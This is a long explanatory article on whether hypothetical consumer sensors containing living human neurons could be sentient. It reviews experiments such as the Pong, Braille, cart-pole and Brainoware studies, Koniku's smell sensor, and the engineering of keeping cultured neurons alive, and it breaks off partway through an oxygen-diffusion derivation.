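# Consumer devices containing living neurons: whether they would be sentient, and what stands in the way of building them

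## The imagined device and the questions it raises

A living-neuron device is a hypothetical consumer product in which living nerve cells, connected to electronics, do a perceptual task such as recognising a face or a smell. Several companies and university laboratories have already connected living neurons to chips. Engineers and philosophers have used real and invented examples to ask whether an artefact containing nervous tissue could have feelings, and what its makers and owners would owe it if it did.

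The running example is a palm-sized household sensor that looks like a smoke alarm and sits on a shelf by the front door. Inside, a sealed chamber of warm nutrient liquid holds 800,000 human neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip surface dotted with small electrodes that can both stimulate the cells and record from them. A camera or chemical sensor monitors the room, and software called the encoder converts its readings into patterns of weak electrical pulses. The neurons fire in response, and other software, the decoder, translates their firing into an answer, such as that a family member is at the door or the milk has gone off. The owner sees a light or a message on a phone. Unlike other household gadgets, the device contains living cells that need nutrients and will die.

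The number of neurons comes from an existing machine, the CL1, a laboratory unit made by the Australian company Cortical Labs. Mezha's *Австралійський стартап представив перший у світі "біологічний комп’ютер"* gives its count as 800,000, or roughly one neuron for every hundred thousand in a human brain. The task also has some basis in reported work. According to CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026), a cluster of these units with 16 million neurons in total learned in two days to recognise speech and to tell who was speaking. CNews gives no accuracy figure, so the claim is better evidence of what developers are attempting than of what they have achieved.

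### Where the neurons come from

The neurons for such a device can be grown from an adult's skin or blood cells, so nobody has to give up brain tissue. A laboratory reprograms the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any type of cell in the body, and then uses chemical signals to turn them into neurons. Mezha reports that the neurons in the CL1 are made this way. They are human neurons with the donor's genome, but they have never been part of a person's brain.

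How brain-like the result is depends on how the laboratory then grows the cells. In a neural culture, technicians spread separate cells over a surface, where they settle into a thin layer and connect with their neighbours over the following weeks. The cells form a working network, but without the layers and regions of a brain. A brain organoid grows in three dimensions from stem cells that organise themselves into a clump resembling part of a developing brain. The organoids that University of Bristol researchers recently used to process Braille letters were about a millimetre wide and held around 10,000 nerve and supporting cells, according to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. The example device uses a flat culture, with far more neurons than those organoids but much less brain-like structure. It is disputed whether the number of neurons or their organisation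 matters more for feeling.

### Sentience, valence and moral status

Sentience here means the capacity to have felt experiences, especially good or bad ones. A sentient creature can feel heat as well as register it. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of such an experience. At least in principle, an experience could have no valence. For example, a device might faintly experience a smell without liking or disliking it. Its situation would be quite different from that of a device that felt pain at every wrong answer.

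Some of the people who build these systems use "sentient" more loosely. When Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported in 2022 that cultured neurons had learned to play the video game Pong, they called the culture sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions". Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer at the time, stressed that he did not mean consciousness. In *Navigating the Ethics and Ontology of Human Neuron-Microchip Biocomputers*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Kelly Arenson objects that this definition includes almost anything with a sensor, even her blood pressure monitor, which responds to her body whenever it gives a reading. The objection seems right, and it applies to the imagined device too, which would count as sentient in this loose sense as soon as it worked.

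Intelligence is also a separate matter from sentience. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face performs the same task as the example device, yet few people think the phone feels anything. High accuracy would therefore not prove that the neurons felt anything, and a culture that never learned to tell two faces apart might still find the pulses unpleasant.

Felt experience matters here because of its link with moral status. A being has moral status when its own interests count, so that someone can wrong it and not merely damage it. Arenson suggests that many people consider sentience necessary for moral status, though perhaps not sufficient, whereas few would grant moral status to something just because it was intelligent. Her students agreed that ChatGPT was intelligent in some sense and deserved no rights. Torrance (2014), writing on the moral status of artificial agents,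 groups consciousness with satisfaction and suffering, which puts valence near the centre of the question. Some people dispute the link because they hold that things without feelings can have moral status, and others because they think sentience is too hard to verify to serve as a criterion.

### The rat-neuron robot

No single author invented the living-neuron device, but Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher who worked at the University of Reading, raised many of the questions about it in a 2010 paper on robots with biological brains. He had a working robot of this kind, which *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* (Warwick, 2013) describes. The team separated neurons from the cortex of rodent foetuses and grew 100,000 to 150,000 of them over an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes. They linked the culture to a small wheeled robot with an ultrasonic sensor. When the robot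 came close to a wall, the sensor reading fell below a threshold and triggered a pulse at one electrode. If neurons near a second electrode then fired, the robot turned.

The researchers chose that pair of electrodes by searching the culture for an existing connection. Neurons at the output had to respond to more than 60 per cent of the pulses at the chosen input, and to no more than 20 per cent of the pulses anywhere else. Warwick calls the culture the sole decision-maker in the loop, which is true in one sense, but the team had built the robot around a reflex the culture already had. The robot also sometimes turned when no wall was near. It did get better at avoiding walls. Warwick attributes this to pathways growing stronger with use, but concedes that temperature, humidity and how the cells settled probably played a part.

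He estimates that a three-dimensional culture could hold about 30 million neurons, which is in line with the brains of many animals. Later cultures might hold billions of human neurons, and he asks whether a robot with as many of them as a person should have similar rights. Sceptics about conscious machines have often relied on the difference between a human neuron and any technological copy of one, and some have concluded that consciousness emerges when enough human neurons are densely enough connected. In *The disappearing human–machine divide*, Warwick (2013) argues that anyone who holds that view has no grounds for ruling out consciousness in a robot whose brain consists of enough human neurons. He adds that moving on wheels would not rule it out either, because some people who have no legs also move about on wheels.

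The argument is strong against a sceptic whose only objection to computers is that they are made of silicon. It is weaker when applied to the example device, because the conclusion then depends on what counts as "enough", and on whether the number of neurons and their connectivity suffice without the architecture of a brain. Separating the cells destroys any circuits they had formed, and a flat culture never rebuilds them. A critic who thinks that structure matters can accept the point about wheels and still deny that the device feels anything.

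Warwick also saw no reason why such a robot could not walk. According to UA.News' *Robot dog with a chip based on living neurons created in Australia*, Cortical Labs showed a robot dog in 2026 that a small group of neurons steered to a target on a simple layout. The researchers say the technology is not yet fast or efficient.

### The Koniku Kore

Of the products that companies have tried to sell, a smell sensor comes closest to the example device. Oshiorenoya Agabi, founder of the Californian start-up Koniku, presented the Koniku Kore at the TEDGlobal conference in Tanzania in August 2017. It was the size of a modem and contained mouse neurons, and Agabi said it could recognise the smell of explosives. According to BBC's *TEDGlobal*, he also said it could sit on a desk with its neurons alive for "a couple of months". He called the device a world first. In an AFP story published as IndustryWeek's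 *In New Leap for AI* (2017), he said that a system of biological neurons with its own intelligence was five to seven years away.

proto.life's *The Birth of Wetware* describes the mechanism in more detail, drawing on a reporter's 2018 visit to Koniku. A supplier turned mouse skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells. Koniku edited their DNA so that the resulting neurons would carry receptors, proteins that bind to a particular substance. The neurons were supposed to fire when they encountered the substance, and the electrodes were supposed to pick up the signal. A test chip held 200,000 neurons around 120 electrodes. The prototype had a shell about eight inches wide and a kill switch that customers had requested. During the visit, the staff exposed a batch of neurons to a chemical and looked for spikes, but saw none. They explained that the cells, at six days old, were still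 too young.

By 2020 the product was called the Konikore, and it had become less clear what it contained. Agabi told the Financial Times that the company used "either Hek cells or astrocytes", according to TechSpot's *Bomb-sniffing sensors to be tested in airports*. Neither is a neuron. HEK cells are a standard laboratory line descended from human embryonic kidney cells, and astrocytes are support cells of the brain. A year later, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Is a Giant Purple Nipple the Digital Nose of the Future?* again described living nerve cells, which lasted a month before they needed replacing. Accounts of the device's size also differ. Bloomberg Businessweek compares it to a steering wheel, while CNN says it is half the size of a smartphone and weighs under 350 grams.

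Cell type matters a good deal to the question of sentience. A kidney cell with an odour receptor is a living chemical detector, and hardly anyone would worry that it has feelings. By CNN's account, the cells detected the odours, and the chip passed their signals to a machine-learning system that classified them.

Evidence that the Konikore worked comes mainly from the companies with a stake in it. Airbus (2020), Koniku's commercial partner, ran double-blind field tests in Alabama with local police and FBI bomb technicians. It announced a "perfect score" in detecting explosives but did not say how many samples the device had tested. Timothy Swager, a chemist at MIT, told CNN that Koniku's claims would take "some technical miracle", and Kenneth Suslick of the University of Illinois was troubled that nobody had published the details. Agabi answered that customers saw the data under confidentiality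 agreements, but this left outsiders with nothing to check. The basic principle has independent academic support. *Olfaction on a chip* describes growing living olfactory neurons directly over electrodes on a custom circuit, so that the chip could detect the spikes they produced when an odour molecule bound to them.

In 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up a stricter version of the same idea. The Sociable's *DARPA O-Circuit Wants Drones that Can Smell Danger* reports that the agency's O-Circuit programme seeks a drone that navigates by smell, using biological odour receptors and a living processor that can learn and remember. Silicon may help decode the signals, but DARPA (2026) requires that the living unit supply the core information that directs the drone. The neurons in the example device must likewise contribute to recognition, because a device that used them only as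 a detector would raise a much smaller question.

### The Nyooro

In *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, the ethicists Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai imagine a consumer device built on this idea. At a technology fair in Las Vegas in 2030, a chief executive unveils the Nyooro, a smartphone a thousand times faster than the models of 2020, with a battery that lasts ten days. It owes its performance to a chip with lab-grown human neurons, which rewires itself to suit the user's habits. A journalist asks whether computers that use human brain matter raise ethical concerns.

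The phone in the story performs a quintillion operations a second, but speed is an odd selling point for a device made with neurons. Neurons are slow, as the neuroscientist John Donoghue told the BBC when the Koniku Kore appeared, and their advantage is what they can do with little energy. A sensor that learns one household's faces would be a more believable product, but it would raise the same ethical worry. In the Pong experiment, the neurons received unpredictable stimulation after a miss and predictable stimulation after a hit. Savulescu and colleagues think it is at least possible that such a system might come to experience the first as pain and the second as pleasure.

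In his published reply, Kagan says that there is no evidence of conscious experience in neurons on a dish, and that they cannot feel pain because they have no pain receptors. The lack of receptors counts against the kind of pain that an injury causes, but not against other unpleasant experiences such as fear and grief, which don't begin at pain receptors. The lack of evidence for conscious experience carries weight only if there is some way to look for such evidence.

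### Between a computer and an animal

The device is a useful test because it separates features that normally occur together, so people have to say which of them their views about sentience depend on. Like a computer, it is manufactured, owned and designed for a task, but its working part is living nervous tissue, as in an animal. Someone who is sure that computers feel nothing because they are made of the wrong material cannot give that reason here. Someone who is sure that dogs feel pain usually has several reasons, including the dog's nervous system, its yelp and the way it guards an injured paw, but of these the device has only the nervous tissue.

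The ways we already treat animals and machines give no clear guidance either. Arenson wonders whether brains on chips are more like pets or self-driving cars. Savulescu and colleagues ask whether using such a device for mental labour would be any worse than using an ox to pull a cart. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because an ox can balk or bellow, and its driver can see when it has had enough. The only output from the neurons in the sensor is through the decoder, which the designers built to report faces.

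The device raises the questions of whether anyone could build it, whether it would feel anything, and whether making and selling it would be morally and legally acceptable. These questions are connected. If a flat culture is too crude for reliable recognition, engineers will be tempted to use tissue that is organised more like a brain, which on many views of consciousness would make feeling more likely. Knowing whether the device feels anything would settle only part of the moral and legal question, since making or selling a device that felt nothing could still wrong the person whose skin cells went into it.

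## How neurons on a chip receive signals and learn a task

Laboratories have already given neurons simple tasks by connecting them to an encoder and a decoder, as in the example device. But in some of these systems, the software around the neurons could do the task without them, so it is hard to tell what the neurons contribute.

### The path of one signal

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane jumps for about a millisecond. The jump, or spike, travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it can make other neurons more or less likely to fire. A small electrical pulse near a neuron can set off a spike, and a nearby electrode can detect a spike from the voltage change it causes in the surrounding liquid.

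Multielectrode arrays differ greatly in how much they can record. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) used an array with eight electrodes for each organoid, set 200 micrometres apart. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Pong experiment that used a chip with 26,400 electrodes. Only 1,024 of them could record at once, or about one for every thousand cells. The input was more limited, because the chip could control only eight stimulation electrodes independently in the layout the team needed. In both systems, the neurons received all their information about the outside world through eight electrodes.

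The Braille system is the closest of these to the example device, because it takes a sensor reading and names what was sensed. A robot arm slides a soft tactile sensor across a raised letter for 400 milliseconds. A camera inside the sensor detects a change in brightness wherever the letter deforms the sensor's gel. Software divides the camera's view into eight regions, one for each electrode, and calculates four numbers per region. Each number sets one property of the pulses at the matching electrode.

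| Measurement in each region | Property of the pulses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of brightness changes | Number of pulses | 4 to 10 |
| Time from first change to last | Length of each pulse phase | 50 to 300 microseconds |
| Time of greatest activity | Delay before the first pulse | 0 to 4,000 microseconds |
| Variation in activity over time | Current | 4 to 20 microamps |

Every pulse has a positive phase followed by an equal negative one, which limits chemical reactions that could damage the electrode or the tissue. Liu and colleagues chose the ranges after testing how the organoids responded. Currents below 4 microamps rarely produced a spike, and adding pulses increased the number of spikes almost proportionally.

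After a single pulse, the organoid's activity mostly returned to its earlier level within 60 milliseconds, and after a longer train of pulses, within about 100. The electronics sample the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, and software registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. The software discards the first 10 milliseconds, when the pulse contaminates the recording, and counts spikes for the next 500. This reduces one organoid's response to a letter to eight spike counts. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns to classify data from labelled examples, predicts the letter from these counts. The system can process one letter a second.

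*Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from three organoids on an array of 4,096 electrodes. Near and distant parts of the network responded almost simultaneously, in one large burst, rather than activity spreading outwards from the stimulating electrode. This could be a problem for any sensor that uses such tissue, because a decoder cannot tell two inputs apart if both produce the same burst.

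The Braille organoids gave more varied responses, perhaps because their stimulation was gentler. Nadimi and colleagues applied a nominal 100 microamps through a line of at least 26 electrodes, several times the highest current in the Braille work. Liu and colleagues found that moving identical pulses from one electrode to another shifted the centre of the organoid's activity by roughly 20 micrometres, but the direction of the shift had no simple relation to the electrode's position. A decoder has to be trained on the responses of a particular piece of tissue, so a replacement organoid would presumably need its own.

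Responses can also fade with use. By the seventh day of the experiment by Nadimi and colleagues, a stimulus activated only about 10 per cent of the array in organoids that had been through several sessions, compared with about 93 per cent in an organoid of the same age that had never been stimulated. This finding is preliminary because there was only one organoid for comparison, but it could matter for consumer devices, since a sensor by a busy front door would stimulate its neurons far more often than once a day.

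### Teaching neurons through feedback

The Braille signals run in one direction, from sensor to answer. In a closed loop, the neurons' output changes the input they receive next, as it did in Warwick's wheeled robot. Closed loops were in use before that robot. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* credits Steve Potter's group with first connecting a culture to a simulated animal, and describes a later experiment in which a culture controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008), Chao, Bakkum and Potter noted that many early systems had no defined goal, or avoided obstacles through a fixed response without learning. They aimed to train a culture towards a goal.

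In the Pong experiment, the best-known attempt at this, Kagan and colleagues used a thin layer of cells on a chip, either about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from induced pluripotent stem cells. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area delivered 75-millivolt pulses. Which electrodes were active indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated how near it was, rising from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. Elsewhere on the chip, the researchers marked out two sets of "motor" regions. More firing in one set moved the paddle up, and more firing in the other moved it down. The game updated every 10 milliseconds, and the system could respond to a spike with a new pulse in about 5 milliseconds.

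Warwick's team had searched each culture for a connection that already worked. The main Pong experiment used the same layout for every culture, so the neurons would have to organise their activity to suit it. The decoder was simple and did not learn, but it did give some help. Cultures often fired more on one side than the other, which would have driven the paddle to one edge and left it there, so the software rescaled each region's activity towards 20 spikes per second. This correction was limited, and cultures with very lopsided activity never did better than the controls.

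When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of stronger, 150-millivolt pulses at random electrodes and times. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The idea of using noise as a penalty came from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to this theory, a living system tends to keep its sensory input close to what it predicts. Surprise measures how improbable an input is under those predictions. Variational free energy is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it limits surprise. A system can do this by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. The noise after a miss was unpredictable, so a culture could avoid the surprise only by not missing.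 This meant the researchers didn't have to know which synapses to strengthen. Whether cells could find such noise unpleasant is a separate, moral question.

Sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen across 399 sessions. Of these, 138 used human neurons from 11 cultures and 101 used mouse neurons from 9. The controls were chips holding only nutrient liquid (80 sessions), living cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball (42), and a program that moved the paddle at random (38). Only the human and mouse neurons that received the full game improved. They also missed fewer serves and produced more rallies of over three hits. Kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no learning in a further test.

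The paper plots the rally lengths and reports the improvement as t values, which compare a change with the uncertainty about it. These were 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. If they come from comparing each session with itself, they correspond to changes of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Those are fairly large effects, but repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent, so the 138 sessions from 11 cultures are weaker evidence than 138 independent sessions would be. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips, which left them more room to improve, although they ended ahead of every control. The team did not randomise the experiments or keep the experimenters unaware of which condition they were running. The standard of play was also low, since four hits in a row were enough to count as a long rally.

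A follow-up of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. In one version, silence replaced both the noise and the regular bursts. In another, there was no feedback, and a missed ball bounced off the back wall and stayed in play. All the cultures received the ball's position, but only those with full feedback improved significantly (t = 7.48). Silence still led to longer rallies than no feedback. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this is because the ball restarted in a random direction after the silence, so a miss still had an unpredictable result.

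That explanation fits the free energy principle. Another measurement fits it less well, because silence left the neurons' firing more disordered than noise did, yet the cultures learned less from silence. The paper describes its results as supporting the theory but not conclusive. It also mentions a more conventional possibility, that regular bursts stabilise the synapses involved in a hit while noise disrupts the others. A device maker could use the feedback rule without deciding between these explanations. A bigger problem would be that the learning did not reliably carry over from one session to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each time.

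### Adding an artificial coach

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used an algorithm to find which pulses helped organoids grown from mouse stem cells learn a simulated version of the cart-pole problem. In this standard test of control systems, a cart moves from side to side to keep a hinged pole upright.

To map each organoid before training, the researchers located as many neurons as they could, stimulated each one 50 times, and recorded which others fired within 18 milliseconds. They used this map to choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, coded as a pulse rate, and two whose firing rate would set the force on the cart. They preferred pairs with strong existing connections, so the organoid began with something like Warwick's ready-made reflex. If the pole never stayed up for more than ten seconds during the first training cycle,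 they chose different neurons.

Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The system then delivered rapid pulses to a separate set of neurons as a training signal, but only if the organoid's average over the last five attempts had fallen below its average over the last twenty. Under "adaptive" training, a reinforcement-learning program chose two neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs that had previously led to better balancing. For comparison, the researchers sometimes stimulated five neurons in random order or gave no training pulses.

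A 15-minute cycle counted as a success if the best tenth of the organoid's attempts reached a level that the best random computer controller achieved only one per cent of the time. In a 2024 preprint covering 16 organoids, 22.8 per cent of cycles met this standard under adaptive training, compared with 4.4 per cent under random training and 2.3 per cent with no training pulses.

The version published in Cell Reports in 2026 reported a more impressive result, with a success rate of 46 per cent under adaptive training and 4.5 per cent under random training, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). The training schedule seems to explain much of the difference between the versions. University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a page for potential licensees, links the figure of over 45 per cent to continuous adaptive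 training and gives about 23 per cent for experiments that alternated between methods. The lower figure is fairer to compare with random training, and it is still about five times the rate for random training. The data that Robbins (2025) released under the preprint's title cover 19 organoids and 432 training cycles, a substantial amount for this field.

Some of the learning took place in the computer, which recorded what had worked and used that record to choose the next pulses. But the program did not directly control the cart. While the pole was up, its angle could affect the cart only through the tissue, so better balancing implies that the tissue's response had changed. This is better evidence that the living cells contributed than improvement in a system with a trained decoder would be.

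After 45 minutes of rest, performance had returned to its starting level. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, Lena Smirnova, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies learning in organoids, called short-term memory "a very good step" towards long-term memory. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that lasting improvement would probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning.

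### Training only the decoder

A device maker could avoid the problem of forgetting by leaving the neurons untrained and teaching only the software that reads them. This is the idea behind reservoir computing. An input disturbs some complicated system, the reservoir, and a simple program learns to interpret the disturbance. If *u* is the input and *x* is the state of the reservoir, then at each moment

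*x*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t* − 1), *u*(*t*)) and *y*(*t*) = *W x*(*t*).

The function *f* describes how the reservoir reacts. Training adjusts only *W*, the set of weights that turns the reservoir's state into an answer, *y*.

This works because a good reservoir spreads a few inputs over many variables and mixes them with traces of recent inputs. Two spoken words that are hard to tell apart using a weighted sum of the raw sound may be easy to tell apart using a weighted sum of the reservoir's states. The reservoir has to react differently to different inputs and consistently to the same one, and its memory of old inputs has to fade. A network of neurons may meet these conditions, but so do many lifeless systems. *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing* (2015) tested artificial reservoirs of up to 400 nodes on recognising spoken digits. It also notes that reservoir computing resembles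 the way a locust's brain processes smells, which is encouraging for a smell sensor, though the sensor would not necessarily need living cells.

The best-known living reservoir is Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues presented in 2023. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes a system that stimulates a human brain organoid with electrical pulses through a high-density electrode array, records its response and decodes that response with software. The team tested speech recognition with Japanese vowels. An encoder used features of each sound to set which electrodes stimulated the organoid and how strongly. A decoder then applied logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the organoid's firing rates. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a 2025 review, reports an accuracy of 78.0 per cent, plus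 or minus 5.2, on this task. In a second task, predicting a chaotic equation, the system achieved a regression score of 0.82.

*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that Brainoware's accuracy in speech recognition began at about 51 per cent and rose with training. The review also reports that the organoid's connections changed, which suggests that Brainoware was more than a fixed reservoir. In a product, such changes might improve recognition, but they could also leave the decoder with weights that no longer suit the organoid.

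It is hard to judge how much the organoid contributed to the 78 per cent accuracy without knowing how well the same regression performs on the sound features alone. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their Braille experiment. They recorded each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, giving 1,300 samples. Guessing would be right less than 4 per cent of the time. Using responses from three organoids, each about half a millimetre across, the classifier was 59, 62 and 67 per cent accurate with each one separately and 83 per cent accurate with all three together. The same type of classifier was 82 per cent accurate when given the stimulation pattern directly, with no organoid involved.

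So the letters were already readable in the pulses before they reached any living cell. They were harder to read from a single organoid's eight spike counts, because those contain less detail than the 32 numbers in the stimulation pattern. Combining three organoids made up for the loss.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids provided resistance to noise. When they corrupted half the channels in four ways, the classifier that used three organoids kept accuracies between 68 and 83 per cent, while the one that used the stimulation pattern fell to between 55 and 67 per cent. The gap was widest, at 83 to 55 per cent, when the random noise followed a bell curve.

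The comparison is less favourable to the tissue than it appears, because the researchers added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the living cells never had to deal with a damaged signal. The test measured how well a classifier coped when some of its numbers were wrong, and the organoid version had three different responses to every letter to fall back on, while the stimulation version had only one description. A fairer test would have put the stimulation pattern through three simulated random networks and corrupted their outputs. The organoids might still have done better, but the published figures cannot show this. The researchers describe the experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, and say that it was not a test of learning.

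### How to tell what the neurons contribute

The 2026 Doom demonstration attracted far more attention than the Braille work but is much harder to assess. Cortical Labs posted a video in which about 200,000 human neurons on a chip controlled a character in the 1993 shooting game. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character clumsily wandered through corridors and fired at enemies, and often died. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had connected the neurons to a standard learning algorithm during a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. The combination outperformed the algorithm alone. According to the article, this suggests that the cells contributed to the learning.

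That may be so, but the article gives no scores, and removing the neurons is a crude test because it also removes the extra, changing signals they send to the algorithm. Those signals could help even if the neurons had learned nothing about Doom. For example, a little randomness can lead a learning program to try actions it would otherwise neglect. Ruling this out would require testing the algorithm with random numbers in place of the spikes, matched to the neurons' average firing rate and its variation.

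Random substitution is one of several controls that would help to separate the tissue's contribution from the software's. Another, which Liu and colleagues used, is to bypass the tissue and connect the encoder directly to the decoder. If performance stays the same, the neurons are unnecessary for the task, even if they respond strongly.

Researchers can also silence the connections between neurons while leaving everything else in place. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the cart-pole study, learning disappeared when the team blocked the organoids' synapses with two drugs, NBQX and APV. This is strong evidence that learning required communication between neurons. It does not quite prove that lasting changes in the synapses produced the improvement, because the drugs also interfere with the signals that carry information about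 the pole to the output neurons. APV alone would be a more selective test, because it blocks a type of receptor that many long-lasting synaptic changes require but leaves much of the fast signalling intact.

Researchers could also replace the living tissue with something simpler. Robbins and colleagues point out that a hydrogel, a water-rich gel containing no cells, has shown learning when connected electrically to a version of Pong. Improvement at Pong is therefore not enough to show that neurons are responsible. The finding does not invalidate the earlier Pong result, because chips with kidney cells or only liquid failed to improve in that experiment. For a perceptual task, the most useful substitute would be a small simulated network with as many inputs and outputs as the living one.

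The electronics can also produce misleading results. During early Pong trials, the software sometimes counted its own stimulation pulses as spikes, so information about the ball could reach the paddle without passing through a neuron. Kagan and colleagues began to suspect this when chips without neurons seemed to favour some electrode layouts over others. They then made the software ignore its recordings whenever it sent a pulse.

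For the example device, a convincing trial would compare a living culture, the same culture with its synapses blocked, a simulated network and a direct connection. All four would use the same camera, encoder and training examples, and each would have a new decoder of the same kind trained for it. The living culture would have to outperform the simulated network and the direct connection to justify including it in the product. Liu and colleagues tested their classifier on samples from the same set of recordings used to train it, which is reasonable for comparing encodings but doesn't show whether a sensor would still recognise people days after setup. The trial should therefore also run for several weeks.

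### Compared with an ordinary chip

Of the tasks tried with neurons on chips, recognising Braille and speech come closest to something a buyer might want, but the results are not yet good enough for a product. At 83 per cent accuracy, a door sensor that recognised faces would get nearly two of every ten arrivals wrong. The task should be easier in one way, because a household has fewer faces than the alphabet has letters. But the Braille classifier was always given one of 26 known letters, while a door sensor would also have to detect unfamiliar faces, which is harder than choosing from a list.

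Having only eight electrodes is a more basic obstacle. In the Braille system they carry 32 numbers a second, but even a small black-and-white picture of a face, 100 pixels on each side, contains 10,000. The encoder would have to reduce the face to a few dozen numbers that stay much the same when a person turns their head or puts on glasses, and that differ from those of everyone else in the house. Producing such numbers is most of the work of face recognition. An ordinary program could then identify the person by comparing the numbers with a stored list, so the neurons would be unnecessary.

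A robot in *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, a 2025 paper, shows how much the electronics can take over from the neurons. The four-legged robot was linked to a human brain organoid, but a laser sensor detected the obstacles. When the sensor found one about 25 centimetres away, a small computer sent an alert, and laboratory equipment then shone a preset pattern of light on the organoid. The organoid could respond to the alert but played no part in detecting the obstacle.

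Smell is a more promising task for living neurons, because a handful of chemical sensors produces few enough readings to fit through eight electrodes with little encoding. Cells that carried their own odour receptors, as Koniku planned, would need even less. But a simple classifier can also work directly on so few readings. The support vector machine in the Braille system is a small program by current standards, and a cheap processor could run one without warm liquid or nutrients.

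The case for putting neurons in the device would be stronger if they offered something an ordinary chip lacked. Supporters often mention low energy use, though that depends on what it takes to keep the cells alive. They also mention quick learning, and *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes the small amount of training such systems need as particularly promising. A sensor that could learn a new lodger's face from two or three glances would be useful, but phones already learn their owner's face in less than a minute. Neurons would have to show their advantage in a task where ordinary software needs many more examples. Kagan presents biological computing as one tool among others, and he told Scientific American that a pocket calculator would beat him at long division.

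Haussler says the cart-pole work is meant to advance brain research and the treatment of neurological disease, not to replace robot controllers with brain tissue. His view seems sensible given the evidence so far. Closed-loop training has changed how living networks behave, but the organoids lost the change within 45 minutes, and the Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game at each session. A working door sensor built today would therefore almost certainly rely on a trained decoder, which would store the family's faces on an ordinary chip.

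## Keeping neurons alive inside a small product

Even if an ordinary chip stored the family's faces, the neurons in the door sensor would have to stay alive between visitors. Outside the body they have no blood supply, lungs or kidneys, and a hallway is more than 15 degrees too cold for them. *Design and Creation of a Perfusion Circuit for Advanced Long-term Neuromodulation*, an undated Cortical Labs poster by Doherty, Azadi and colleagues, describes keeping neurons alive for more than three or four hours outside an incubator as the main challenge for such systems. Laboratories rely on incubators and on staff who feed the cells, and a household device would have to replace both.

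### What the cells need

Cultured neurons live in a liquid called the medium, which contains glucose, salts, amino acids and growth factors. The cells burn the glucose with dissolved oxygen and release carbon dioxide, lactic acid and ammonia. Most media need some dissolved carbon dioxide to keep their acidity steady. In ordinary air it escapes and the liquid becomes too alkaline, so incubators contain about 5 per cent carbon dioxide. They also keep the air humid, since evaporation would concentrate the salts around the cells.

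The table compares two ways of meeting these needs. The laboratory conditions are mainly those that *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes for human neurons at Cortical Labs. They are fairly standard, and *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) gives almost the same incubator settings for rat neurons. The last column describes the prototype life-support circuit on the poster.

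| Need | In the laboratory | In the prototype circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Incubator air dissolves into the medium | A gas exchanger keeps dissolved oxygen above 70 per cent |
| Nutrients | Staff replace half the medium three times a week | A pump circulates medium, and staff supply 40 ml every two weeks |
| Waste removal | Staff discard the old medium | A filter removes lactic acid and ammonium chloride but keeps protein and glucose |
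| Warmth | Incubator at 37 °C | Heating plate at 37.5 °C |
| Steady acidity | 5 per cent carbon dioxide | A controlled gas mixture holds the pH at 7.4 |
| Sterility | Clean handling and antibiotics | A cap encloses the culture within the circuit |

Neurons survived in the prototype for 28 days, and one culture played Pong in it for 18 hours. But Doherty and colleagues plot only 24 hours of temperature, oxygen and acidity data, a short test for a device that would have to run unattended for months. The pump also needs careful adjustment, because faster flow brings more oxygen and food but can stress the cells or tear them off the chip. Air bubbles are another risk, and the prototype's cap included guides to control them.

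### How thick living tissue can be

A flat culture takes oxygen from the liquid directly above it. In thicker tissue, oxygen has to diffuse inwards past cells that use it up. The centre of a sphere without blood vessels runs out of oxygen at a size that depends on how readily oxygen diffuses through the tissue (*D*), its concentration at the surface (*C*), and the amount that each unit of volume consumes per second (*M*).

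Imagine a smaller sphere of radius *r* inside the tissue. In a steady state, the oxygen entering it each second equals the oxygen that the cells inside it consume:

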